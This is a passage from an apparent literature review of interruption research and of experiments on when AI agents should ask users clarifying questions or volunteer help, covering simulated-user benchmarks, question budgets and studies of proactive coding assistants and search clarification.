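Okoshi and colleagues looked for breakpoints while people were using their phones. They later tested the approach on a very large number of users of Yahoo! JAPAN's app, who responded faster to alerts held for a breakpoint than to alerts delivered immediately. This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory study can give that breakpoints occur often enough in ordinary phone use to be useful.

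Response time is a poor measure of the harm an interruption does. A person responds fastest when she already has the phone in her hand and nothing better to do, and a company that wants people to open its alerts will be satisfied with fast responses. If response time is measured from when the alert appears, it also leaves out how long the program held the alert. A full comparison would include the cost of that delay, as the bounded-deferral models do.

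### When the measures disagree

Evidence suggests that ratings, prices, lost time and physical strain often give different estimates of the cost of an interruption, so it matters which one a designer chooses.

Ratings also disagree with one another. Kapoor and Horvitz told people to click "Busy" only if they would not stop to look at an alert they knew was urgent, yet people asked at random times clicked it 73 per cent of the time. In the two office studies by Fogarty and colleagues, people chose the most extreme of five ratings only about 30 per cent of the time. The jobs differed, but the number of choices probably mattered too, because someone with only two may click "Busy" to mean "I would rather not".

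People's ratings of interruptions also don't match the time they lose. Adamczyk and Bailey found that badly timed pop-ups annoyed people more but did not measurably slow their return to work. In the experiment by Mark and colleagues, people who had to answer a supervisor's questions spent less time on their e-mails but felt more stressed, so a program trained only on the time data would have learned that interruptions help.

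Stated prices probably miss costs that people do not notice. For someone who values her time at $60 an hour, $1 is worth one minute. But in Iqbal and Horvitz's 2007 logs, people took eight or nine minutes on average to return to any program they had left after an alert, and they did not realize how long they had been away. Some of that time was useful work, so the true cost is less than $8 or $9, but a person who thinks she only glanced at a message will not include any of it in her price.

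Physical signs could reveal strain that people don't notice or report, and a watch or camera could record them without asking the person anything. Akbar and colleagues (2019) used thermal imaging to study stress from e-mail interruptions, and Bolton and colleagues (2021) worked on detecting interruptions from the brain's electrical activity. But good news or climbing stairs can also make the heart race, so a device that detects strain still has to determine whether an interruption caused it.

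The right measure depends on which loss matters. For a nurse preparing a dose, it is the chance of an error, even if she feels calm. For someone who will turn off all her alerts if they irritate her, it is annoyance, even if each alert takes only a second. Likewise, when a language model scores how much attention an agent's question would take, as in some recent experiments with simulated users, the score is useful only if it agrees with the loss people suffer. Matching people's ratings would not be enough to show that it does.

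### Privacy and differences between people

Better estimates usually need more information about the person. BusyBody's log included window titles, file names and web addresses, along with the user's location and whether she was speaking. BusyBody could run entirely on her computer or send its logs to a server to combine her activity on several machines. An employer with access to that server could learn which files and web pages she had opened and where she had been, as well as whether she was free.

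Microphones worry people most, although the one Fogarty and colleagues used logged only when sound began and ended, not the sound itself. Removing it lowered the accuracy of the managers' model from 87.7 to 81.6 per cent, made a small and statistically unreliable difference for the researchers, and made none for the interns. Many people in these jobs could therefore have kept microphones out of their offices with little loss of accuracy. The other sensors reveal less; a door switch, for example, cannot record a conversation.

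In a talk summary on Microsoft's site, *Constructing and Evaluating Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility*, Fogarty claims that a laptop with a built-in microphone and no extra equipment identifies the worst moments to interrupt someone significantly better than human observers do. In the ten-person study, this was true for the managers (86.8 per cent), but for the researchers the laptop only matched the observers (76.8 per cent).

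People differ so much that a program has to learn about each one, but it has no data on a new user. Fogarty and colleagues found that it could start with other people's answers. A model for the researchers made better early predictions when it also used the managers' ratings, each counting for a fifth as much as a researcher's. Those ratings had less influence as the researchers' own answers came in. This reduces the number of questions each new user has to answer, but other people must first answer questions and agree to share their answers. One of the ten participants asked to have the sensors removed early because the requests for ratings annoyed her.

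## Experiments on AI agents that question simulated users

Collecting ratings from people at work is slow, and each request for a rating is itself an interruption. Most researchers who study questions from AI agents therefore use a second language model to simulate the user. A simulated user is always available, doesn't get annoyed and costs little. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) paid about $4,200 for the 6,348 runs in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, or roughly 66 cents each.

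### How the experiments work

The researchers start with a task that agents can usually complete, such as fixing a bug or querying a database, and remove some of the details. They give the missing details to a simulated user, who reveals them only when the agent asks. They then score the agent on whether it completed the task and on the number or usefulness of its questions.

Choosing what to remove takes some care, because some details don't matter and removing others merely creates a different task. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, had a language model divide each set of instructions into four kinds of information:

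- the goal, or what the agent should deliver
- constraints, such as a budget or a date range
- inputs, such as which file holds the data
- context, such as who "the team" is

They deleted one or two pieces and ran agents several times on what was left. If every run failed, they classed the missing information as critical. If the agents reliably succeeded, they classed the gap as benign. They discarded cases in which the shorter instructions made sense as a new task, as when "users between 18 and 34" became "all users". Of the final 285 tasks, 121 had critical gaps, 70 had benign ones, and the results for the other 94 varied from run to run. Asking about a benign gap wastes the user's time, so including these tasks lets the benchmark detect needless questions as well as missing ones.

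Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, instead had human annotators put three to five gaps into each of 300 coding and database tasks. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick a stop has to be. Others contain contradictory instructions. An agent usually discovers the gaps only after it has started work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task but not look at the database, its questions covered 11 per cent of the gaps, compared with 61 per cent when it had full access.

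The simulated users in these benchmarks follow strict rules. In HiL-Bench, a language model compares each question with the list of gaps and returns either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". Pu and colleagues' simulated user answers only questions about the deleted details and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgment.

### Whether agents notice what is missing

Agents that do well with full instructions do much worse when they have to find out what is missing. The table gives HiL-Bench results for four models. A model passes a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeds.

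| Model and type of task | Passed with all details | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that matched a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
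| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4, coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, coding | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

The pass rates are so low partly because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. The two GPT models rarely asked questions. Gemini asked about most of the gaps in the database tasks, but nearly two-thirds of its questions there did not match any gap.

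Trinh and colleagues combine the last two columns into a single score, Ask-F1. If R is the share of gaps the agent asked about and P is the share of its questions that matched a gap, then

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

This stops an agent from scoring well by asking about everything. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has an R of 80 per cent but a P of 8 per cent, so it scores 14.5 per cent.

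Ask-F1 does not account for stakes. A gap that leads to a misformatted table counts the same as one that leads to deleted records, and a needless question counts the same whether the user is free or busy. The benchmark also gives no credit for sensible guesses, because Trinh and colleagues rejected any gap that an agent could fill by guessing or searching. In practice, many gaps are like the choice of a refundable flight, where guessing is better than asking.

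They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 for a question that matched a gap and lost 0.1 for one that did not. By the threshold formula from the decision models, this encourages any question whose chance of matching a gap is above 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25 per cent. A further reward at the end for the share of gaps found lowers that threshold. On new tasks, the trained model asked about more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and passed more often. Training on database tasks also helped with coding tasks. The size of the penalty affects how freely the trained agent asks, and the researchers chose it without measuring how much a question burdens the user.

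A third benchmark, AskBench (2026), limits the number of turns in a conversation and measures redundant questions, according to *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026).

Benchmarks give conflicting results on which models ask too many questions. Pu and colleagues divide the improvement in success by the number of questions, and conclude that GPT-5.2 asks too many and Gemini models too few. In HiL-Bench, the slightly later GPT models asked too few. The instructions given to the agents may explain part of the difference. Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions in which agents could ask at any time, but the prompt warned that the task might lack critical information and told them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Every task had something missing, so GPT-5.2's rate is not obviously too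 high, though Gulati and colleagues call it over-asking.

Agents do better when they can ask questions. Pu and colleagues deleted one detail from tasks that five models had nearly always passed, and the pass rates fell to between 45 and 61 per cent. Letting the models ask raised these rates by 11 to 32 percentage points. With two details missing, the rates fell to between 35 and 44 per cent, and asking raised them by 27 to 42 points. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more harm than deleting it, because agents tended to assume they knew which file the user meant.

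### Calculating whether a question is worth asking

An agent that notices a gap still has to decide whether to ask about it. The experiments in *Value of Information* had two language models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, make that decision by calculation. In one of them, the model tries to guess which of 100 animals the simulated user has in mind. Before each turn it goes through these steps:

1. It estimates the probability of each animal, given the answers so far.
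2. It proposes several yes-or-no questions.
3. It answers each question on behalf of every animal. Combined with the probabilities, this gives the chance of hearing "yes".
4. It supposes that the user has given each possible answer, estimates the probabilities again and works out what its best guess would then be worth.
5. It subtracts the value of guessing now and the price of the question.

It asks the question with the highest net value, or makes its guess if no question has a net value above zero.

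A correct guess earned 1 point in the animal game and 10 points in a second game, in which the model had to diagnose one of 15 diseases. The same increase in the chance of being right was therefore worth ten times as much in the disease game. In the other two domains, the model predicted which of three flights a user would choose, based on that user's earlier choices, and shopped online from an incomplete request.

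The researchers compared this method with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide without a set rule, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They report that the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. On the flight task, GPT-4.1 scored 0.36 with an average of 1.5 questions. With a fixed number of questions, it needed four to reach that score, and with no questions it scored 0.17.

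Examples from the two games show how the calculation adapts to stakes. With a confidence threshold of 90 per cent, the model asked 17 questions before guessing an alpaca. With the calculation, it made the same guess after eight. On a medical case, the model stopped after nine questions under the threshold, 90 per cent sure of the wrong disease. With the calculation, it continued to 13 questions and changed its answer.

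The method did worst when the penalty for each question was highest. In the guessing games with Gemini, it scored 1.38 at a penalty of 0.10 per question, while the best alternative scored 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. Its largest reported advantage, 1.36 points, came at a penalty of 0.05, but another table for the same model, games and penalty shows an advantage of only 0.26 over the best alternative. The results described as "matched" also include some narrow losses. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01, the method scored 14.14 in the games, while always asking the maximum number of questions scored 14.40.

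The researchers call the method parameter-free because nobody has to tune a threshold, but they supplied a complete list of possible answers, a payoff for each outcome and a penalty for each question. An agent booking a trip has none of these. To use the method, it would need, for example, a payoff for buying a ticket to the wrong airport. The method also needs reliable probabilities, and the models' estimates were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

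### When an answer comes too late

This calculation compares asking now with acting now. An agent on a long task can also ask later, when it knows more but may have done some of the work wrong. Gulati and colleagues measured how much less useful an answer becomes over the course of a run.

They switched off the agents' ability to ask and inserted the missing fact themselves, as a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the number of actions the same model needed when it had full instructions. They expected an answer to lose value as the agent took more actions that depended on the missing fact. If C(t) is the share of such actions among those taken by time t, then

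value at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

An agent that learns at the second step that a report should use fiscal quarters loses almost no work, but one that learns this after building the tables by calendar quarter has to rebuild them.

The researchers used 84 of the tasks that Pu and colleagues created. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests agents on short tasks with software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests them on repairs to real code.

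| When the fact arrived | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input | SWE-Bench Pro, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
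| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, telling the agent its goal 10 per cent of the way through the run restored almost all the lost success. Telling it at 30 per cent restored only a quarter as much, and telling it at 70 per cent did not help.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information, such as where to find the data, keeps its value until about halfway through a run. The figures support this only weakly. The success rate was 0.36 when the information arrived at 30 or 50 per cent of the run, compared with 0.33 when the agent never received it. With 28 combinations of task and model, that difference amounts to about one combination. Here too, most of the benefit had gone by 30 per cent.

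The abstract also claims that any type of answer leaves the agent worse off than no answer if it comes after the midpoint of the run. On MCP-Atlas this holds for input information, but late goal information made practically no difference. The claim is wrong on SWE-Bench Pro, where success was higher than with no answer even when the answer came 90 per cent of the way through the run. This was true for constraints (0.68 against 0.56), goals (0.71 against 0.46) and inputs (0.75 against 0.63). The paper's discussion of constraints accepts that late answers did not make things worse on that benchmark.

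Late answers may help more with code because an agent can revise a patch after writing it. But the researchers' measure of time probably exaggerates the effect. Some of the coding tasks took only one action, so all five messages arrived at that action and none was really late. On the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, agents failed too often for timing to matter. Even with full instructions, they succeeded in only 20 per cent of the goal cases.

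The safest conclusion is that an agent should settle what it has to deliver within its first few actions. Asking then probably also disrupts the user least, since they have just handed over the task and still have it in mind. An agent can wait longer to ask where the data is, since it may find the data by looking. But in the 300 free sessions, which used the office tasks, GPT-5.2 did not ask its first question until 43 per cent of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 until 50 per cent. An agent also cannot ask everything at the start, because many gaps in the HiL-Bench tasks showed up only once the agent had begun to explore.

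### Putting a cost on each question

The experiments so far count every question as equally costly. Zhang and colleagues instead tried to measure how much attention each question demands. They charge one unit for every optional request to the user, and up to two more if the request is hard to read or not worth asking:

A = Σ [1 + e(q) + w(q)]

The sum runs over all the optional requests q in a conversation. A language model judge scores each request from 0 to 20 for readability (r) and from 0 to 10 for value (v). The surcharges are e = 1 − r/20 and w = 1 − v/10. A request scores high on value only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent's tools cannot find it, the task needs it and the user can supply it.

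Suppose an agent asks a traveller which airport she prefers, and the judge scores the question 16 for readability and 8 for value. The penalty for asking is 1 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 1.4 units. If the agent then asks for her travel dates, which she gave in her first message, the judge might score that question 18 for readability but 0 for value. Its penalty is 2.1 units, even though it is easier to read.

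To test the formula, two annotators compared 120 pairs of transcripts without seeing the scores. In half of the pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions. When the annotators picked one conversation in these pairs as more tiring, it was the one with the higher cost 75 per cent of the time. The judge's scores for value alone predicted 74 per cent of the answers, while the scores for readability alone predicted 57 per cent, which is not reliably better than chance. People seem to mind a pointless question more than a badly worded one.

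The test supports the formula only as a way of ranking conversations. It does not show that a question with a cost of two units is twice as tiring as a question with a cost of one. The researchers picked pairs whose costs differed by at least half a unit, which made agreement more likely. The annotators were also reading other people's conversations, so they could judge how tiring the questions looked but had no work of their own to return to.

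The formula also leaves out requests that company policy requires, such as checking a customer's identity or confirming a change. With no limit on questions, agents made an average of 3.4 required requests and 2.8 optional ones per conversation.

### Limiting the number of questions

An interruption budget caps the number of optional questions an agent may ask during one task. Zhang and colleagues tested budgets of one, two and three questions with eight language models in retail, airline and telephone customer service and in online shopping. Their simulated users began with a vague request and gave details only when asked. The reward is the benchmark's score for completing the task, from 0 to 100.

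| Budget | Attention cost saved | Saved if required requests also count | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 38% | 86% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 27% | 92% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 17% | 94% | 80% |

The total reward column makes limits on questions look less harmful than they are, because agents that asked nothing already earned about 35 points. Unlimited questions raised this to about 49, and an agent limited to one question loses about half of that gain.

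Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how much the user values her attention. Agents' questions beyond a budget of three earned about 1.8 reward points per unit of attention cost. Suppose a point is one percentage point in the chance of success, and a failed task loses the user an hour. Then 1.8 points are worth about 65 seconds, and the extra questions are worth answering only if a unit of attention takes less of her time than that. Nobody has measured how long a unit takes. A user who sits watching the agent might answer a clear question in 15 seconds, but one who has to leave a half-written report could easily lose more than a minute.

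Telling agents to ask sparingly, without a cap, reduced the interruption cost by only 16 per cent. A cap limits the number of messages, but one message can contain several questions. With a cap of one message, 64 per cent of messages contained several questions, compared with 53 per cent with no cap. Combining questions is often good for the user, who is interrupted once instead of twice. It also explains why agents limited to one message kept 93 per cent of the gain from asking in the shopping task, where the message could cover size, color and price, but only 20 to 35 per cent in the other areas. A cap can even encourage questions. In the shopping task, agents that knew they had three questions used 10 per cent more of the user's attention than agents with no cap.

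Results varied far more between models than between budgets. With no budget limit, GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained between 7 and 8 points per unit of attention, while none of the other six models gained more than 3.3. In telephone customer service, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points over asking nothing, whereas GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. GPT-5.4, which did badly on HiL-Bench, gained 3.0 points per unit across the four areas, so the newest models may do better on HiL-Bench than those its researchers tested.

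A good budget therefore depends on the model. When a unit of attention was valued at three reward points, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one. Giving every agent the same small budget will most restrict the agents whose questions are most useful.

### Why the calculated value of a question failed here

Zhang and colleagues also adapted the method in *Value of Information*. It had done well in the earlier experiments, but here agents that used it had about 4 per cent higher attention costs than agents with no limit and earned two points less reward.

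For each proposed question, the agent in the adapted version lists up to five interpretations of what the user needs, predicts the replies, and estimates how much an answer would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation. It asks the question if the expected rise is more than about 0.27. In a guessing game that awards one point for the right animal, this rise equals the value of the question. In customer service it may not, because an answer can make the agent surer of what the user means without changing what it should do. The adapted rule therefore rewards questions for reducing uncertainty, which is a weakness according to the decision models.

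The agents' estimates were also poor. They put the typical rise at 0.45, so 82 per cent of the questions passed the test. Across the questions they approved, the estimated gain did not correlate with the judge's score for value. In the earlier experiments, the model assigned probabilities to a given list of 100 animals or 15 diseases. Here it had to come up with the interpretations itself, and the right one might not be among them.

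The rule was also easy to bypass. It did not apply to confirmations or suggestions, and in the customer-service areas an agent could ask a rejected question anyway after two revisions.

In a follow-up with three GPT models, the researchers closed these gaps by applying the rule to every optional question and combining it with a budget. These agents asked as often as agents with only the budget, but earned 4.5 fewer reward points, and the judge scored their questions 8.8 points lower on a 100-point scale. The bad estimates had made the agents choose worse questions. Zhang and colleagues caution that the experiment tested their version of the method, not the original in its original setting.

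The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Both include an online shopping task, and *Value of Information* reports no real advantage for its calculation there. With GPT-4.1, the calculation tied with the best alternative when the penalty for asking questions was lower (0.60 each). When the penalty was higher, it scored 0.52, slightly less than an agent that asked nothing (0.54). In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the adapted rule did about as well in shopping as a plain budget with the same attention cost. The method's clearest successes are on tasks with a short list of possible answers and a known payoff for each.

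### Reviewing a question before asking it

A budget limits how many questions an agent asks but doesn't help it choose them. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a review step. Before an optional question reaches the user, a second call to the same language model approves, rewrites or blocks it. This call receives everything the user has said, word for word, and a summary of what the agent's tools have found.

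With the same budget, the review saved a further 13 per cent of the attention cost, and the agents earned about as much reward as agents without review that used the same amount of attention. The review removed 20 per cent of the questions that the judge had scored 4 or lower and 5 per cent of those scored 8 or higher. Without a memory, the reviewer removed good and bad questions alike and lowered the reward slightly. In one test on telephone service, the share of repeated questions about the customer's phone line was 36 per cent without memory, 18 per cent when the reviewer saw more of the recent conversation and 1 per cent with the full record of replies.

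The evidence that the remaining questions were better is weaker. Review raised the value of questions by 3.5 points in the main judge's scores on a sample of about 2,000, but the rise was 0.7 points in the scores of a judge from another company, which could be chance. The second judge's scores also matched those of human annotators less often, although the researchers had developed the scoring instructions using the first judge.

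In the shopping task, the review mistakenly blocked questions about what size the shopper wanted because the product page listed the available sizes. About 95 per cent of the questions it blocked there concerned requirements that only the shopper knew. The judge could not detect this because it scored only the questions that agents asked. The researchers found the problem by reading records of the test runs. It is also visible in the results, since the agent learned fewer of the shopper's hidden requirements with review than without it.

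They then told the reviewer to give a specific reason for every block, which raised the reward in the shopping task by 5.2 points for three models. The same instruction seemed to lower the reward by 9.4 points on a small set of retail tasks, though that estimate was very uncertain.

### Users with nothing else to do

None of these simulated users has a primary task, so a question interrupts no work and causes no resumption lag. The timing of questions therefore makes no difference, and three in one minute count the same as three spread over an afternoon. These experiments use question counts and effort scores, whereas earlier experiments measured disruption by time, errors and stress. Pu and colleagues list interruption, delay and loss of trust as drawbacks of asking, but leave weighing them against the value of an answer to later work.

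Simulated users also reply at once, whereas the Electric Elves users took five minutes on average to answer at a workstation. Suppose an agent's run lasts ten minutes and it asks about the goal after one minute. If it keeps working and the user replies five minutes later, the answer arrives 60 per cent of the way through the run, when goal information had almost no value on MCP-Atlas. An agent with a question about its goal should therefore usually stop and wait, or work only on parts that don't depend on the answer. The forced messages could not test this because they involved no waiting.

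The results also depend on the instructions given to the simulated user. Zhang and colleagues repeated part of their study with the benchmarks' original instructions. With no limit on questions, the attention cost fell by 47 per cent for GPT-6-Astra and by 24 per cent for GPT-4.1. With a limit of one question, reviewing questions had raised GPT-6-Astra's reward by 11.7 points, but under the original instructions reviewing lowered it by 2.5 points. It is unclear which instructions produce a more realistic user.

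Findings on whether an agent notices missing information, or can still use an answer halfway through a task, depend mainly on the agent. But the right number of questions depends on what else the user is doing, so a question budget tuned on simulated users is only a starting point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the next studies have people work with several agents and report their effort, their fatigue and whether they would keep using the agents.

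## Studies of people working with assistants that ask or volunteer help

Unlike simulated users, programmers and people searching the web have other work to return to. Researchers have recorded how they react when software starts the interaction. Most of these studies gave people assigned tasks in a single session, but a field study of software developers and an analysis of search logs covered work that people had chosen for themselves.

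### Help that programmers did not ask for

Chat assistants normally wait for a request, so programmers have to describe their problem and copy code back and forth. A proactive assistant, which offers help unprompted, could save them some of that effort. In *Need Help?* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested this with 65 university students.

Each student wrote Python code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. Some tasks were to add features to a program for an online store, and others involved an unfamiliar software package. The basic proactive version listed three suggestions after the student had paused for five seconds, each with a one-sentence summary that she could expand or ignore. It left at least 20 seconds between lists, but responded at once when her program failed. Another version could also preview a suggestion as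 a change to her code. A "persistent" version waited only five seconds between lists and offered five suggestions at a time.

| Version | Increase in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18.0% | 90% |
| With preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

All three versions helped students pass more tests, but fewer than half of the students with the persistent version preferred it. Students with the persistent version opened more suggestions per task than those with the basic version (9.5 against 6.4) and copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1), though these differences could be due to chance. A company that measured only how much work people finished would miss the problem until users turned the persistent version off.

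The experiment does not show that unrequested help is better, because the proactive assistants could see the student's code and the ordinary one could not. That difference may explain some or all of the gain. One participant called the ordinary assistant "pretty useless" because it could not see the code. The persistent version also lacked the instructions that steered the others toward useful kinds of suggestion, so students may have disliked its suggestions as well as their frequency.

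### Choosing the moment for an offer

In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at timing. Eighteen computer science students each did three programming tasks of up to 30 minutes, with a different assistant for each. One assistant only answered requests. Another sent messages and edited code unprompted. The third did the same and also had a visible cursor labeled with its current activity, and people could hold separate conversations with it beside particular lines of code.

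The students completed 50 of the 54 tasks, in just under 17 minutes on average, and no assistant made them reliably faster. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the disruption at 1.6 with the assistant that waited, 4.6 with the plain proactive one and 3.8 with the one that had a cursor. According to the abstract, the cursor and the separate conversations eased disruption, but the difference in ratings between the two proactive assistants was not statistically reliable.

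The proactive assistants intervened 398 times. People took up 53 per cent of these interventions and ignored or missed 35 per cent. The other 12 per cent counted as disruptions, meaning that the person turned to the intervention, found it unhelpful, and dismissed it or undid the change.

Pu and colleagues took their timing rules from research on interruptions, and some worked much better than others. People took up 73 per cent of the interventions that came after they pasted in several lines of code, and 67 per cent of those that came after they ran their program. Both events tend to mark the end of a step. Interventions after 30 seconds without activity did badly, because people who had stopped typing were often thinking hard. Researchers using office sensors had also found it difficult to tell silent concentration from idleness.

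Finishing a block of code should also be a breakpoint. It triggered 107 interventions, more than any other event, but people ignored about half of them. Many of these messages only acknowledged the finished code and asked whether the person needed more help, so they offered little even if the timing was good.

Pu and colleagues also report that most disruptions happened while people were implementing code they had planned. But by their figures, that stage accounted for only 18 of about 55 disruptions, or a third, and for 38 per cent of all interactions with the assistants, so it had no more than its share. Debugging and refactoring (restructuring code that already works) accounted for almost a third of the interactions but only five disruptions. The remaining stages, such as designing a solution or rearranging code, accounted for 30 per cent of the interactions and about 32 disruptions. These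 counts include conversations that people started themselves, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that an assistant should be more cautious while someone is planning or rearranging code than while they are fixing a bug.

### Five days of developers' own work

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested a proactive assistant in a professional code editor made by JetBrains, where two of the researchers worked. Fifteen developers completed the study, using the assistant for five days on their own projects, in 12 programming languages.

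The assistant offered advice on code quality at three points: just after a developer made a commit (recorded a finished set of changes in the project's history), after she sent the editor's AI an unclear request, and after she rejected an edit the AI proposed. A small notice appeared, and she could open the advice, dismiss the notice or ignore it.

| When the notice appeared | Notices | Opened |
|---|---|---|
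| After a commit | 155 | 52% |
| After an unclear request | 35 | 46% |
| After a rejected AI edit | 39 | 31% |

Developers dismissed 62 per cent of the notices that followed a rejected edit, and one said the notices felt "like advertisement". Kuo and colleagues conclude that people welcome help at the boundaries of their work but resent it in the middle of a task.

The researchers call the advantage of commits significant but report no statistical test of it, and their figures support a weaker conclusion. If every notice were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 52 to 31 per cent, but it could easily produce the gap between 52 and 46. Notices given when a request was unclear, which most people would call a mid-task moment, did almost as well as those after a commit. The notices came from only 18 computers, so even the larger gap is less certain than the number of notices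 implies.

The three points differed in more than timing. After a commit, the assistant offered to review finished work. After a rejected edit, it offered more AI help to a developer who had just turned some down, and she may have dismissed the offer for that reason. The notice also appeared in the corner of the screen after a commit and next to the cursor in the other cases.

Bailey and Konstan avoided this problem by asking everyone the same questions and changing only when they asked them. The results for AI assistants are consistent with the advantage Bailey and Konstan found for asking between tasks, but don't independently confirm it. To do that, researchers would have to offer the same advice on the same code to some developers just after a commit and to others in the middle of an edit.

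The rates still help in deciding when an offer is worth making. If each unopened notice does one unit of harm, notices after a commit break even when each opened one does about 0.9 units of good (0.48/0.52). Notices after a rejected edit break even at about 2.2 units (0.69/0.31). However, opening a notice doesn't mean that the advice was good. Only 27 per cent of the developers rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable, although 66 per cent said that the assistant helped them finish faster.

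Developers opened about the same share of notices throughout the five days, which the researchers take as a sign that the novelty did not wear off. But the number of computers in use fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth. If people who disliked the assistant were the first to stop using it, the rate among the rest could stay level while its overall appeal fell.

### Whether welcome help still disrupts

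People can want help and still find it disruptive. Pu's students took up more than half of the unprompted interventions, and several said the proactive assistants made them more efficient, but the students rated those assistants as far more disruptive than the one that waited. Chen's students passed more tests with the persistent version, but most of them preferred the ordinary chat. These results fit the experiment by Mark and colleagues, in which a supervisor's questions raised stress whether or not they concerned the task at hand.

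The size of the disruption is less clear. Pu and colleagues did not count an intervention as a disruption if the person found it useful, however long she then needed to find her place again, so their figure of 12 per cent leaves out any disruption from useful interventions. None of the three programming studies reports how long people took to get back to their own code, the resumption lag that the memory experiments measured.

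Two of the studies timed how long people spent on the assistant's contributions. Pu's students took about 19 seconds per interaction to read and deal with them when the assistant was proactive, compared with 34.5 seconds when it only answered requests. Kuo's developers responded to suggested code after 45 seconds when the assistant started the conversation and after 101 seconds when they started it themselves. Both research teams see this as a sign that well-timed help is easier to take in.

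There are simpler explanations. People who go to the trouble of asking probably have a harder problem, and the answer to a hard problem takes longer to read. In Kuo's study, 42 per cent of the suggestions that developers requested were example snippets they had to adapt, compared with 15 per cent of the unprompted ones. Most of the rest were ready-made changes they could apply directly. Pu's students finished no sooner with the proactive assistants, so they must have spent any time they saved on something else, perhaps more interactions.

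Help can also cause problems later. Half of the students in Pu's study came to rely on the assistant to write the code while they reviewed it. One noticed paying less attention to exactly what it was writing, and some worried that the code would be hard for them to maintain.

Timing is also a problem outside programming. In *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026), 21 engineers from one company did creative writing with a system that inferred when they needed help. They could express themselves better with it, but most other measures, including workload, showed no reliable difference. Participants also complained about when it intervened and how much control they had. Most of them were new to creative writing, so they had more reason to welcome help than experienced writers would.

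### Questions put to people searching the web

A clarifying question takes more effort from a person than a suggestion does, because she has to answer it before she benefits. Search engines have shown such questions for years, usually in a panel above the results with a few answers to click. Someone who types "Bellevue" might be asked whether she means the city in Washington, the one in Nebraska or the hospital in New York.

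Studies consistently find that the quality of the question matters a great deal. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), a laboratory study, found that good questions improved both people's searches and their satisfaction, while poor and even middling ones did harm. It concludes that asking nothing may be better than asking a poor or middling question. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) reports that people find longer questions about a specific aspect of their search more useful.

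*Asking Clarifying Questions*, by Zou, Sun and colleagues, from the same year as the laboratory study, tested what happens when a search engine asks several questions in a row. The 89 participants searched for information on set topics, such as a visit to Bellevue, Washington. Some saw no questions, and others saw a mixture of good, middling and poor ones. A poor question on the Bellevue topic might ask what they wanted to know about the New York hospital of the same name. Afterwards, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

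| Questions during the search | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| None | 3.33 |
| A poor one, later another poor one | 2.97 |
| A poor one, later a good one | 3.04 |
| A good one, later a poor one | 3.28 |
| A good one, later another good one | 3.33 |

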